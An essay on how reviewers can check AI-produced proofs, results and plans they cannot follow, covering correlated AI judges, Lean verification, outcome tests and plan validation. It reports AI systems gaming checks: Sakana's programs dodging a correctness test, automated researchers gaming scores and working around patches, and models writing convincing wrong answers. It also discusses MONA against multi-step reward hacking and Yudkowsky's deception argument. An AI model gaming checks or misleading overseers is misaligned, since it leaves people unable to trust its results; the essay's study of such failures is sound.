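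### Objections that do not change the verdict

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *BadScientist*, found that AI reviewers gave acceptance-level scores to fabricated papers whose problems they had themselves noted.

AI reviewers can also accept a flawed proof that was an honest attempt. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the paper on the system that wrote the correct heat-equation proof, reports that the system's AI critic accepted a different proof that relied on a technical claim its references did not establish. Human referees later rejected that proof. The developers then gave it to GPT-5.5 Pro, which partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It recognised how much was missing only after seeing the human solution.

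Averaging scores can easily hide one reviewer's decisive objection. Suppose a proof needs 6 out of 10 for approval, and two reviewers give it 8 while a third gives it 3 because a lemma is false. The average is 6.3, so the proof passes. But if the result depends on that lemma, the proof is invalid regardless of its other merits.

An objection that would invalidate the result if it were correct should therefore block approval until the author repairs the step or someone answers the objection. Jiang and colleagues recommend a similar rule, under which a conference can't accept a paper with an integrity flag unless a senior reviewer overrides the flag.

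*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) provides figures on the drawbacks of a veto. Three inexpensive AI judges graded 1,000 competition proofs using reference solutions. Human graders had passed 341 of the proofs and failed 659.

| Rule for approval | Failing proofs approved | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three judges pass it | 107 | 30 |
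| All three judges pass it | 45 | 76 |

Giving each judge a veto cut false acceptances by more than half but made false rejections about two and a half times as common. Even then, about one in seven approved proofs had been failed by human graders, though most of these had received 4 or 5 points out of 7. More expensive models did not do clearly better. On a sample of 200 proofs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human pass or fail decision about 85% of the time, while rejecting every proof would have matched it 71.5% of the time.

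A person could recover some of the 76 rejected proofs by examining the objections instead of treating them as final. People need a way to overrule the machine, because ProofCouncil's critic rejected one solution at every stage even though human referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions.

### Shared blind spots

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests if they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on a task in which judges choose the better of two answers. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry about the same amount of evidence is:

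effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91–93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. As more judges are added, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so even a hundred judges with a correlation of 0.56 would be equivalent to fewer than two.

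Suppose a reviewer is undecided between two answers and consults two judges, each right 92% of the time. The answer the first judge picks has a 92% chance of being right. If the second judge agrees, that chance rises to 99% when the judges' errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, it rises only to about 95%, because the second judge repeats the first judge's mistakes about 60% of the time.

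Judges can all make the same mistake, so a unanimous verdict can still be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Choosing models from different companies may not help much. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, strong models from different companies shared errors about as often as models from the same company. Combining strong and weak models gave more independent evidence, but a majority vote of the mixture was slightly less accurate than a vote of the three strongest models (91.5% against 93.3%).

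Several AI reviewers are more useful for finding possible faults than for voting. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best single model, GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of the errors that researchers had planted in papers, while all the models together caught 83.3%. Varying the instructions given to one model can have a similar effect. Naik and colleagues found 12 prompts that together led a single open model to catch nearly all of 140 errors, although it caught only 108 with the strictest prompt alone. Combining results in this way also produces more false alarms, so somebody has to check each objection.

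Using a reviewer that hasn't seen the earlier discussion can also help. On one problem, a ProofCouncil critic that had followed the discussion accepted seven intermediate versions of an incomplete proof, while a critic that hadn't followed it rejected all seven.

### People working with AI critics

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on the AAAI-26 conference, which added AI-written reviews to its usual process. Survey respondents valued these reviews for pointing out technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed, but complained of factual errors and misreadings. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, people wrote 80% of the comments about novelty and the paper as a whole, while AI systems concentrated on technical details and the validity of claims. An AI critic may therefore be most useful to a reviewer who understands what a submission is for but can't check every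 step.

The reviewer still has to judge whether an AI's criticism is right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some marked criticisms as correct while admitting that the subject was outside their expertise, with comments such as "this critique seems reasonable". As with an author's answers, it helps to ask the AI for something the reviewer can check.

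People who all read the same AI critique may also lose their independence. In a small feasibility study described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With four raters and one paper, the closer agreement may be chance, and it doesn't show which ratings were better. But if the critique had missed a fatal flaw, all four would probably have missed it too. The AI system rated its own critique 8 and found no faults in it, whereas a participant who went back to the manuscript worried that the critique might be biased. Reviewers can keep more of their independence by reading the submission and writing down their own concerns before they read an AI critique.

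## Results that can be checked without understanding them

An argument can mislead both human and AI reviewers, but sometimes they can test its claims directly. They can replicate an experimental finding, for example, or run the working demonstration included with some security reports. A reviewer who checks the outcome this way can accept an unfamiliar solution without knowing why it works. The check is less useful the more easily a solution that doesn't work could pass it.

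### A calculator in Marseille

In June 1978 Roger Apéry, a 61-year-old French mathematician whom few colleagues ranked highly, told a conference in Marseille that he had proved ζ(3) irrational, meaning that it doesn't equal any fraction of two whole numbers. ζ(3) is the sum 1 + 1/2³ + 1/3³ + …, about 1.2020569. Mathematicians had failed to settle the question for some two centuries. According to Quanta Magazine's *Rational or Not?*, the audience expected a hoax and threw paper airplanes. Apéry wrote down a series of formulas with little explanation, and when someone asked where they came from, he answered that they grew in his garden. *A Proof that Euler Missed* (van der Poorten, 2004) says the lecture turned general scepticism into "rank disbelief".

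One of Apéry's formulas was:

ζ(3) = 5/2 × (1/(1³ × 2) − 1/(2³ × 6) + 1/(3³ × 20) − 1/(4³ × 70) + …)

*Proving A Proof Is A Proof* (Lipton, 2010) retells a story from the mathematician Ron Graham about a talk whose audience was starting to leave. Someone at the back wrote a tiny program on a programmable calculator to test the formula being presented, then interrupted to announce that it held to the calculator's full accuracy, and the audience sat down again.

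Anyone can check Apéry's series for ζ(3) by adding up its terms. The first six come within two millionths of ζ(3), while six terms of the original sum are still off by about 0.012. Fourteen terms of his series match ζ(3) to more than ten decimal places, and a wrong formula is very unlikely to match that closely by accident.

The calculator could not test irrationality, because every number it can display is a fraction. To prove ζ(3) irrational, Apéry needed fractions that approach it unusually fast. His method produces a sequence that begins 6/5, 351/292, 62531/52020. Two different fractions with denominators q and b are at least 1/(qb) apart. Since 351/292 is about 0.0000021 from ζ(3), if ζ(3) were a fraction, its denominator would exceed 1,600. The next fraction raises that minimum to more than 9,700. A sceptic can check as many of these fractions as they like, but only a proof can show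 that the minimum keeps rising forever.

Henri Cohen left the lecture convinced, and he and a few colleagues worked out the missing details. According to Scientific American's *Mysterious Constant That Makes Mathematicians Despair*, it was clear after about two months that Apéry was right. The calculation had given people a reason to study an argument they were about to dismiss, though it had not proved the theorem. Mathematicians took much longer to understand the proof. The number theorist Frank Calegari told Quanta Magazine that a proof "so alien" is hard to generalise, and for decades mathematicians could not extend the method to other important numbers.

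Numerical agreement can mislead when a claim covers infinitely many cases. A standard estimate of the number of primes below a given number is too high in every case anyone has computed directly, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low. Calculation is better for refuting claims. Lipton recalls a supposed proof that relied on a lemma about spaces of every dimension, but the lemma was false even for a line. He also suggests asking whether the same method would prove something known to be false. If it would, the method is wrong, even if nobody has found the faulty step.

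### How Lean checks a proof

A proof checker tests the proof itself instead of individual cases. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can verify. A person or AI system can find the proof by any means. Lean translates it into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from Lean's rules, its axioms and earlier results. The kernel would have rejected the faulty heat-equation proof from the June First Proof round at the step where the cited theorem was too weak.

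Authors can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry" in place of a step, which Lean then assumes, or by adding their own axioms. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, so a reviewer can find such gaps without knowing the mathematics. *A Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3)* (Mahboubi and Sibut-Pinote, 2021) completely verifies Apéry's theorem in Coq, a similar system.

Lean's kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone tries to prove that two positive cubes can add up to another cube, which is impossible. If they forget to write "positive", Lean will accept 0³ + 1³ = 1³ as a proof. A theorem can also be empty because its conditions contradict each other, so any conclusion follows from them.

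The reviewer therefore has to read the final statement and every definition it uses, but not the proof. This can save a lot of work. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved in a 199-page paper that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement of this result takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models in November runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second would take 201 days without a break.

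### The AI proofs of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, all written by an internal model. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast way to do it.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards a proof of the conjecture, sent her first impressions of the paper to her husband, Scott Aaronson, who published them in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and its citations often irrelevant. The proof relies on a newly invented code that she called "some alien craziness". The paper came with a Lean certificate, a formal proof that the kernel accepts, and the conjecture is now a theorem, though a reviewer judging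 by presentation might well have thought the proof hollow. Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by anyone.

On 10 October, Leech and colleagues counted complete certificates for 42% of the 372 results. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI said that formalisation had revealed no errors by the model but had exposed mistakes in a handful of earlier human papers. A missing certificate is only weak evidence against a proof, since OpenAI had followed mathematicians' advice to publish early and expected to formalise the rest.

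In December another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Two spaces have the same topology if a continuous map with a continuous inverse pairs up their points. They are smoothly equivalent if some such map is smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³, which is smooth but whose inverse has a vertical tangent at zero. The conjecture held that every smooth four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere is smoothly equivalent to the sphere, so a single exception, called an exotic sphere, disproves it.

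The Lean proof covers the existence of one exotic sphere and leaves out much of what the six accompanying papers claim:

| Claim | Verified in Lean by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An exotic four-dimensional sphere exists | Yes, by a method that counts monopoles |
| The lead paper's own argument, from Khovanov homology, is correct | No |
| Infinitely many exotic spheres exist | No |
| The Yamabe invariant of an exotic sphere has a particular exact value | No |

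The conjecture is false whether or not the lead paper's argument is right. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) responded by starting a project to formalise that argument, which uses a tool Morrison helped invent.

Who runs the check also matters. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not run Lean when it added the proof to its public collection. GeekRadar reports that a separate public build accepted the theorem, with only Lean's standard axioms and no skipped steps.

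*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) compares the theorem's formal statement in Lean with the usual conjecture. It also searches 327,902 lines of code for skipped steps and added axioms, and finds none. Mathematicians usually state the conjecture for closed spaces, which are compact (roughly, finite in extent) and have no boundary, but the Lean version never requires compactness. The omission is harmless because an infinitely extended space lacks a topological feature that the other conditions require. If such a space could meet those conditions, the Lean theorem might not apply to the real conjecture. A reviewer needs to know some topology to see that the omission is harmless, but nothing about monopoles.

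It can be hard to tell whether a formal statement matches the original conjecture. In August, J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas challenged OpenAI's Lean-checked disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture, which concerns when two groups must be the same if certain algebras built from them are. 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！"AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关"*, reports that Nielsen traced the argument through 37,000 lines of code and concluded that one group in the counterexample doesn't meet the conjecture's conditions. One possible reason is that the code defines a condition differently from the original. This is a single author's objection and may be mistaken, but running Lean again can't settle it because it concerns what was proved, not whether the proof is valid. 梦晨 also describes an audit of five widely used sets of Lean problems, which produced 4,833 findings, including empty theorems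 and statements with counterexamples.

### Passing the test without solving the problem

A Lean proof of the right statement establishes that a result is correct, even if the reviewer can't follow the proof. But most outcome checks are simulations or sets of tests, and a solution can pass these without doing what the reviewer wanted.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from research in which a computer generates many variations of a design, keeps those with the highest scores and repeats the process. One experiment scored simulated creatures on how fast they moved and produced tall, rigid bodies that moved by falling over. Another looked for a way to stop aircraft with as little force as possible. It found forces so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded almost none. In a third, a program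 meant to repair faulty software deleted the file of correct answers, after which the test gave every candidate full marks.

Nobody intended these tricks. The search kept whatever scored well, and the tricks were easier to find than real solutions. But the same collection includes a surprising solution that worked. Researchers asked for ways a simulated six-legged robot could walk with as little foot contact as possible, and assumed it would need some. The search found a gait in which the robot turned over and walked on its elbows. If the goal is to keep moving when the feet are damaged, this is a correct unfamiliar solution. Unlike deleting the answers, it would still work under a different scoring program.

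In February 2025 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write programs for graphics processors (GPUs). It claimed that these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. When outside engineers tried them, one program with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was roughly three times slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. The test apparently left the right answer in memory, where a program that did almost no work could pick it up. Sakana withdrew the affected claims.

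### Limits that apply to every method

A reviewer can reject some claims of this kind without running any code. Suppose a program adds 1 to each of 500 million numbers, and each number takes up four bytes. It has to read 2 GB from memory and write 2 GB back. If the GPU's memory can move at most 2 TB per second, the shortest possible time is:

4 GB ÷ 2,000 GB per second = 0.002 seconds, or 2 milliseconds

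A claimed time of 0.2 milliseconds would require ten times the memory speed that the hardware has, so either the timing is wrong or the program skipped most of the work. Doing all the work takes at least 2 milliseconds on this hardware. If the standard program takes 2.5 milliseconds, no replacement can be more than 1.25 times as fast. This limit applies to any method, including ones the reviewer has never seen.

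The limit wouldn't apply if the data were small enough to stay in the processor's cache, which is much faster but holds far less than 4 GB. A time of 2.1 milliseconds would be possible, but the reviewer would still have to test whether the program gives the right answers.

A long-standing record, unlike a limit of this kind, can be beaten. The usual way to multiply two n × n tables of numbers takes n³ multiplications, but faster methods have existed since 1969. Aaronson lists a method from OpenAI's October release whose running time grows only as n to the power 9/4. The same release includes a method for multiplying whole numbers that beat a record standing since the 1960s. A reviewer who treated either record as a limit would have rejected a correct solution.

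### Nine automated researchers

Anthropic's study of automated researchers, published in April 2026, shows how a series of outcome checks can separate methods that work widely from ones that work only where an AI system developed them. In the main account, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A strong model learns a task from labels that a weaker model provides, many of them wrong, and the aim is to make it perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The score is:

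performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a student at 64.6% would have recovered 0.23 of the gap, and one at 79.4% would have recovered 0.97.

The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel as agents for five days. They proposed their own ideas, ran experiments, shared findings and reached 0.97. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

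Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple but described some as alien, such as a method that scored 0.75. This method measures how well the teacher's label for each training example fits the way the student already groups similar examples, then trains only on the half whose labels fit best. The agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so reviewers who judged proposals by plausibility would probably have rejected some that worked.

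In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), some agents gamed the score by exploiting patterns in the data or weaknesses in the scoring system, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. The agents also found ways around patches to the environment. The paper reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

The score of 0.97 came from held-out data, meaning examples whose correct labels the agents had never seen. Some of these examples came from different collections than the training examples. But the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge essentially turned the test set into a tuning set, so the score is probably somewhat too high. Held-out data also did not expose every shortcut. On the mathematics and coding tasks, methods that exploited quirks of the data did well even on held-out problems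 from harder or different sources.

As a harder test, the researchers applied two methods that agents had developed on chat replies to judging mathematical answers and computer code. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. According to Anthropic, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, and the code result was still about twice the human baseline. The other method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in code. It relied on what the strong model could already do without training, and that model was much weaker at judging code.

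In the last test, at production scale, the researchers adapted a method that had scored 0.78 on chat replies and used it to train Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger commercial model. The best version gained half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they drew too weak a signal from the larger model, since they tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences. Nobody could have predicted this result from the laboratory score, but it doesn't show that the method behind the 0.97 would fail, because they tested only one method.

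### What makes an outcome check strong

Using test cases the author hasn't seen matters more than using a large number of them. A program that fails on one input in a hundred has a 71% chance of passing 34 random tests, but only a 5% chance of passing 300. These figures assume that the author doesn't know the tests in advance. An author who does can write a program that passes all of them, however many there are, and handles nothing else.

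Reusing a test also inflates the winner's score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner warn in their follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, that their best result is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good, the winner would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true level by luck. Scoring the winner once more on fresh data removes this inflation.

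The author should also have no access to the check. Sakana's programs could access the right answer, and one of the evolved programs could delete it. Chen and colleagues had agents train models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents submitted each trained model to a separate evaluator and never saw the test examples. One set of tests was hidden from them entirely. They also had to describe each method before seeing its results, so they could not invent a justification afterwards. On the hidden tests, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours.

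Finally, the measure should be close to what the reviewer wants. Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five sets of tests and combined the scores by their geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two sets and none on the third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so high scores on some sets can't make up for a complete failure on another. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. When agents worked on only one set of tests, their improvements did not generalise.

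A trial in real use comes closest to testing whether a method achieves its goal, but it usually takes the most resources. It therefore makes sense to test methods on new tasks first and run the full trial only on those that pass.

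## Plans that cannot be tried before approval

A hospital replacing its patient records system can't carry out the whole plan before deciding whether to approve it, and neither can a government that wants to release an engineered insect. Failure might be too damaging to risk, or might appear only years later. People can often try parts of such a plan, but a reviewer has to judge the rest by reading it.

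### How well people judge plans

People can struggle to check a plan even when it is written in a precise language. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory showed 62 people sets of rules for a robot playing capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must be true at which times. Participants judged whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, no plan could obey them, or the rules allowed the robot to lose. On average they were right 45% of the time. For half of the rule sets, the correct answer was that every plan would win, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%.

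Participants usually recognised valid rules, but they usually missed rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. For example, the rules might say only that the robot must visit the flag at some point and be at home at some point. A robot that starts at home and then walks to the flag obeys both rules but never brings the flag back. A single losing plan that the rules permit is enough to reject them, so a reviewer should look for one.

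Translating the formulas into English or into a decision tree made no significant difference. People who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better (a correlation of 0.28), but the 13 who knew most were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. According to MIT News (2023), the rule sets were no longer than a paragraph, far shorter than those of a real system. But the participants were new to the game, and the researchers don't claim that experienced operators would do as badly.

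Plans in ordinary language were no easier to judge. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had an assistant built on GPT-3.5 write plans for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Three plans were correct and three had flaws. They asked 248 people whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. People who could not edit the plans trusted the correct and flawed ones at the same average rate, 87%, so their trust was no evidence that a plan was correct (a likelihood ratio of 1).

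With only six plans, the exact match is a coincidence. Not every flaw mattered, since the assistant completed the credit card task 78% of the time without help despite a flawed plan. The plan for two currency exchanges failed more clearly, because it put both exchanges into one step and the assistant could carry out only one action per step. Without edits, this plan never succeeded, yet 80–89% of people trusted it.

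Letting people edit the plans raised success on the currency task to only 10–13%, and it made all three correct plans worse on average. Success with one of them, a plan for setting alarms, fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. Supervising the assistant while it worked helped more on a trip-planning task, where the plan was correct but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that broke the user's conditions. When people could approve or change each action, success rose from 6% to 23%. He and colleagues conclude that involving people in execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning.

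Making reviewers think before they approve may also help, but the evidence is mixed. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five AI-written plans for writing tasks, each with a draft that followed the plan. Three plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. After a first look, one group had to pick a step and identify the assumptions behind it. Another had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. Some participants did both exercises, and a control group did neither.

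People who identified assumptions accepted faulty plans less often than people who answered the what-if questions (p = 0.008). The reported effect size corresponds to a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that identifying assumptions works better than reading the plan. Doing both exercises didn't significantly improve results either, although participants rated the combination most helpful.

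Ghosh and colleagues also ran an analysis that adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, and it seems to contradict this. Its accuracy estimates are 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group, the reverse of the unadjusted order. It also finds that people judged faulty plans more accurately than sound ones, which is the opposite of the raw result. Both reversals would occur if the codes for right and wrong answers had been swapped in the model. In that case, the adjusted analysis would support identifying assumptions. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the benefit of identifying assumptions remains uncertain.

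### Four partial checks on one plan

Reviewers can do more than read a plan and form an impression. Suppose an AI system proposes to move a hospital's allergy records to new software over a weekend:

1. Copy all 400,000 records from the old server.
2. Convert doctors' free-text notes into standard codes, using a new AI method.
3. Switch every ward to the new software.
4. Wipe the old server.

A pharmacist must approve the conversion plan but doesn't understand its method. If the conversion goes wrong, a doctor may prescribe a drug that a patient is allergic to, perhaps months later.

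The pharmacist can start by listing the assumptions behind each step. Copying works only if nobody adds a record while it runs. Conversion requires a code for every allergy that doctors have described. Switching works only if the prescribing software can read the new codes, and wiping is safe only if nothing else still uses the old server. Hospital staff can check three of these assumptions in an afternoon. In interviews by Ghosh and colleagues, one participant who did this exercise noticed that a plan relied on information missing from the source document. An assumption deserves particular suspicion if the main reason to believe it is that the plan fails without it.

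A plan validator is a program that checks the order of the steps. Someone first writes a formal model that states, for each action, what must be true beforehand and what becomes true afterwards. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give the standard definition: a plan is valid if every action is possible in the situation where it occurs and the final situation meets the goal. A model of the hospital's plan might look like this:

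| Action | Must be true beforehand | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|
| Pause entry | Staff can add records | Staff cannot add records |
| Copy | Staff cannot add records | A complete copy exists |
| Convert | A complete copy exists | Correct codes exist |
| Switch | Correct codes exist | Wards use the new software |
| Resume entry | Wards use the new software | Staff can add records |
| Wipe | Wards use the new software | The old server is empty |

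The goal is for wards to use the new software and for staff to be able to add records. The validator rejects the proposed plan at the copying step because staff can still add records at that point. If the author adds a step at the beginning to pause record entry, every step can be carried out, but the plan ends with staff unable to add records. The plan passes once the author also adds a step to resume entry after the switch.

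However, the model includes the assumption that conversion produces correct codes, so the validator would pass the plan even if the new AI method were useless. A Lean proof of the wrong statement has a similar problem, because the check covers only what somebody wrote down.

Within that limit, validators catch errors that AI planners often make. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four AI models 50 tasks described in plain language and checked the results against hidden formal models. The best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a full plan in advance. The systems recognised the ten unsolvable tasks as such in under 10% of attempts. A plan from an AI system is therefore very weak evidence that the task is possible.

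AI systems can also write the formal model and leave the planning to conventional software. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, found that this method raised GPT-5.4's success on disguised logistics puzzles from 7% to 100%. It made no real difference on trip planning (5% without it and 3% with it). Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the logistics puzzles without the method and gained nothing from it. The reviewer still has to compare the formal model with the real situation.

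Testing the riskiest step first saves work if the plan has to be abandoned. Suppose a trial of the conversion method takes four days and has a 30% chance of ending the project. The hospital also needs a network upgrade, which takes 20 days and has a 5% chance of proving impossible. The expected time spent on the two is:

trial first: 4 + 0.70 × 20 = 18 days

upgrade first: 20 + 0.95 × 4 = 23.8 days

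In general, the best test to run first is the one with the highest chance of ending the plan per day of work.

In the trial, pharmacists could compare 3,000 randomly chosen codes with the original notes. If they found no errors, they could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. But an error rate of 0.1% would still mean 400 errors in 400,000 records, so the hospital might have staff check every severe allergy record by hand and rely on the sample for the rest.

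Finally, the hospital can stage the plan so that it can undo the early steps. It could switch one ward first and keep the old server running. Wiping the old server is the only irreversible step, so it should wait until most faults have had time to appear. If each month of use reveals half of the remaining errors, about 98% will have appeared after six months. Staff would have to enter new allergies in both systems during that time, or the hospital would lose them if it went back to the old one. Staging cannot undo harm to a patient, but starting with a small ward limits how many patients are exposed. The hospital also learns little from an early stage about faults that occur only at full scale.

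Staging lets the author revise the plan as results come in. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, and all of them were better at choosing the next few actions, given the results so far, than at writing a complete plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 77% of the time on next actions and 64% on complete plans. Choosing a few actions is a smaller task, which probably explains part of the gap. Feedback helps only if the author looks at it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that the best success rate among the systems they tested fell from 78% to 40% when the systems acted step by step. The systems rarely inspected the current situation, and one impossible action ended the attempt.

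### Training on the overseer's foresight

These checks apply to plans that a system has already produced. Developers can also try to train a system so that it never learns plans whose purpose its overseer can't see. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues propose such a method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, in *MONA* (2025). The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions together earn a high reward without doing what people wanted.

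Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with everything that follows it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and the overseer's opinion of it:

ordinary signal for step t = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA signal for step t = rₜ + aₜ

Here rₜ is the reward that arrives right after step t, T is the last step, and aₜ is the overseer's rating of step t. The overseer considers what the step is likely to achieve later, which is why the approval is called "non-myopic". But the actual later rewards never affect the signal for that step.

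Suppose a system first writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns 1 point if the program passes. It averages 0.50 points with thorough tests and 0.95 with feeble ones. Ordinary training credits those points to the test-writing step, so the system learns to write feeble tests. Under MONA, the overseer reads the tests and rates thorough ones at 0.8 and feeble ones at 0.3. Whether the program later passes no longer counts towards the reward for writing tests, so the system learns to write thorough ones. This works even if the overseer doesn't realise that feeble tests are part of a trick, as long as they see no good reason for them.

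In experiments with test-writing, loan applications and a simple grid world, Farquhar and colleagues report that MONA can prevent multi-step reward hacking that ordinary training causes, even when nobody can detect the hacking. In a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say the resulting agents have long-term plans that follow strategies humans can predict.

The same mechanism makes a system give up strategies that are correct but unfamiliar. AlphaGo learned partly from which games it won, so training could reward a strange move that led to victory. If its training had depended on commentators' ratings of each move, it would probably not have learned moves like move 37, which one commentator took for a mistake. A rating of 0.3 discourages an action just as much when the overseer has failed to understand a good idea as when the idea is bad.

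An overseer can recover some of these strategies by learning why they work, for example from an explanation or a small experiment. Rating the outcome predicted by a highly accurate forecasting system would be quicker but unsafe. The forecast would include the high score at the end of a trick, so the overseer would again reward the trick's first step.

MONA also doesn't stop a system from misleading the overseer within a single step. RLHF, or training on human approval, is already much like MONA, since people typically rate a reply without waiting for its consequences. The models in Wen's experiment learned to write convincing wrong answers under that kind of training. Ordinary training maximises the measured reward, so MONA will often score lower on that measure, and developers have little incentive to use it unless they expect multi-step reward hacking to be a serious problem.

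### Is checking easier than producing?

How much a reviewer loses by refusing plans they can't follow depends partly on how many good plans they could learn to recognise. In 2022 Paul Christiano argued that research in almost every field is much easier to check than to produce. If he is right, people could safely use AI systems for research they could not do themselves.

There is good evidence in some fields that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Apéry's formula, for instance, was much easier to check with a calculator than to find. But most research fields also let people run experiments and discard ideas that fail. Experience in those fields shows that checking is easier when a test exists, but it is much weaker evidence about plans that nobody can try.

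John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, denies that checking a solution is easier in general than producing one. In one of his examples, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. The programmer can choose an easy program, while the reviewer may receive any program.

That is a theorem, but reviewers don't have to accept every kind of program. They can insist on a form that makes stopping obvious, such as a loop that counts down from 100. This rule keeps out every program that runs forever, but it also rejects many that stop. Wentworth's example shows only that if reviewers take submissions in any form, no procedure can always reach a verdict without ever accepting a program that runs forever or rejecting one that stops.

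Wentworth's everyday example is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows hot air out of the window, and outside air leaks into the house to replace it, which undoes part of the cooling. Buyers feel the cold air from the machine and don't notice the leak. They can understand the problem in a minute once somebody mentions it, but knowing to ask about it is difficult. People have disputed how much cooling these machines lose, but the general point doesn't depend on the amount.

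Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, makes the stronger claim that people can't foresee the consequences of a plan by a system that knows more than they do. He adds that such a system could also choose its plans to deceive them. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the Middle Ages, who could study every part and still not know why the air comes out cold. But that person could build one and feel the air, so the comparison is much more persuasive for plans that people must approve before trying them.

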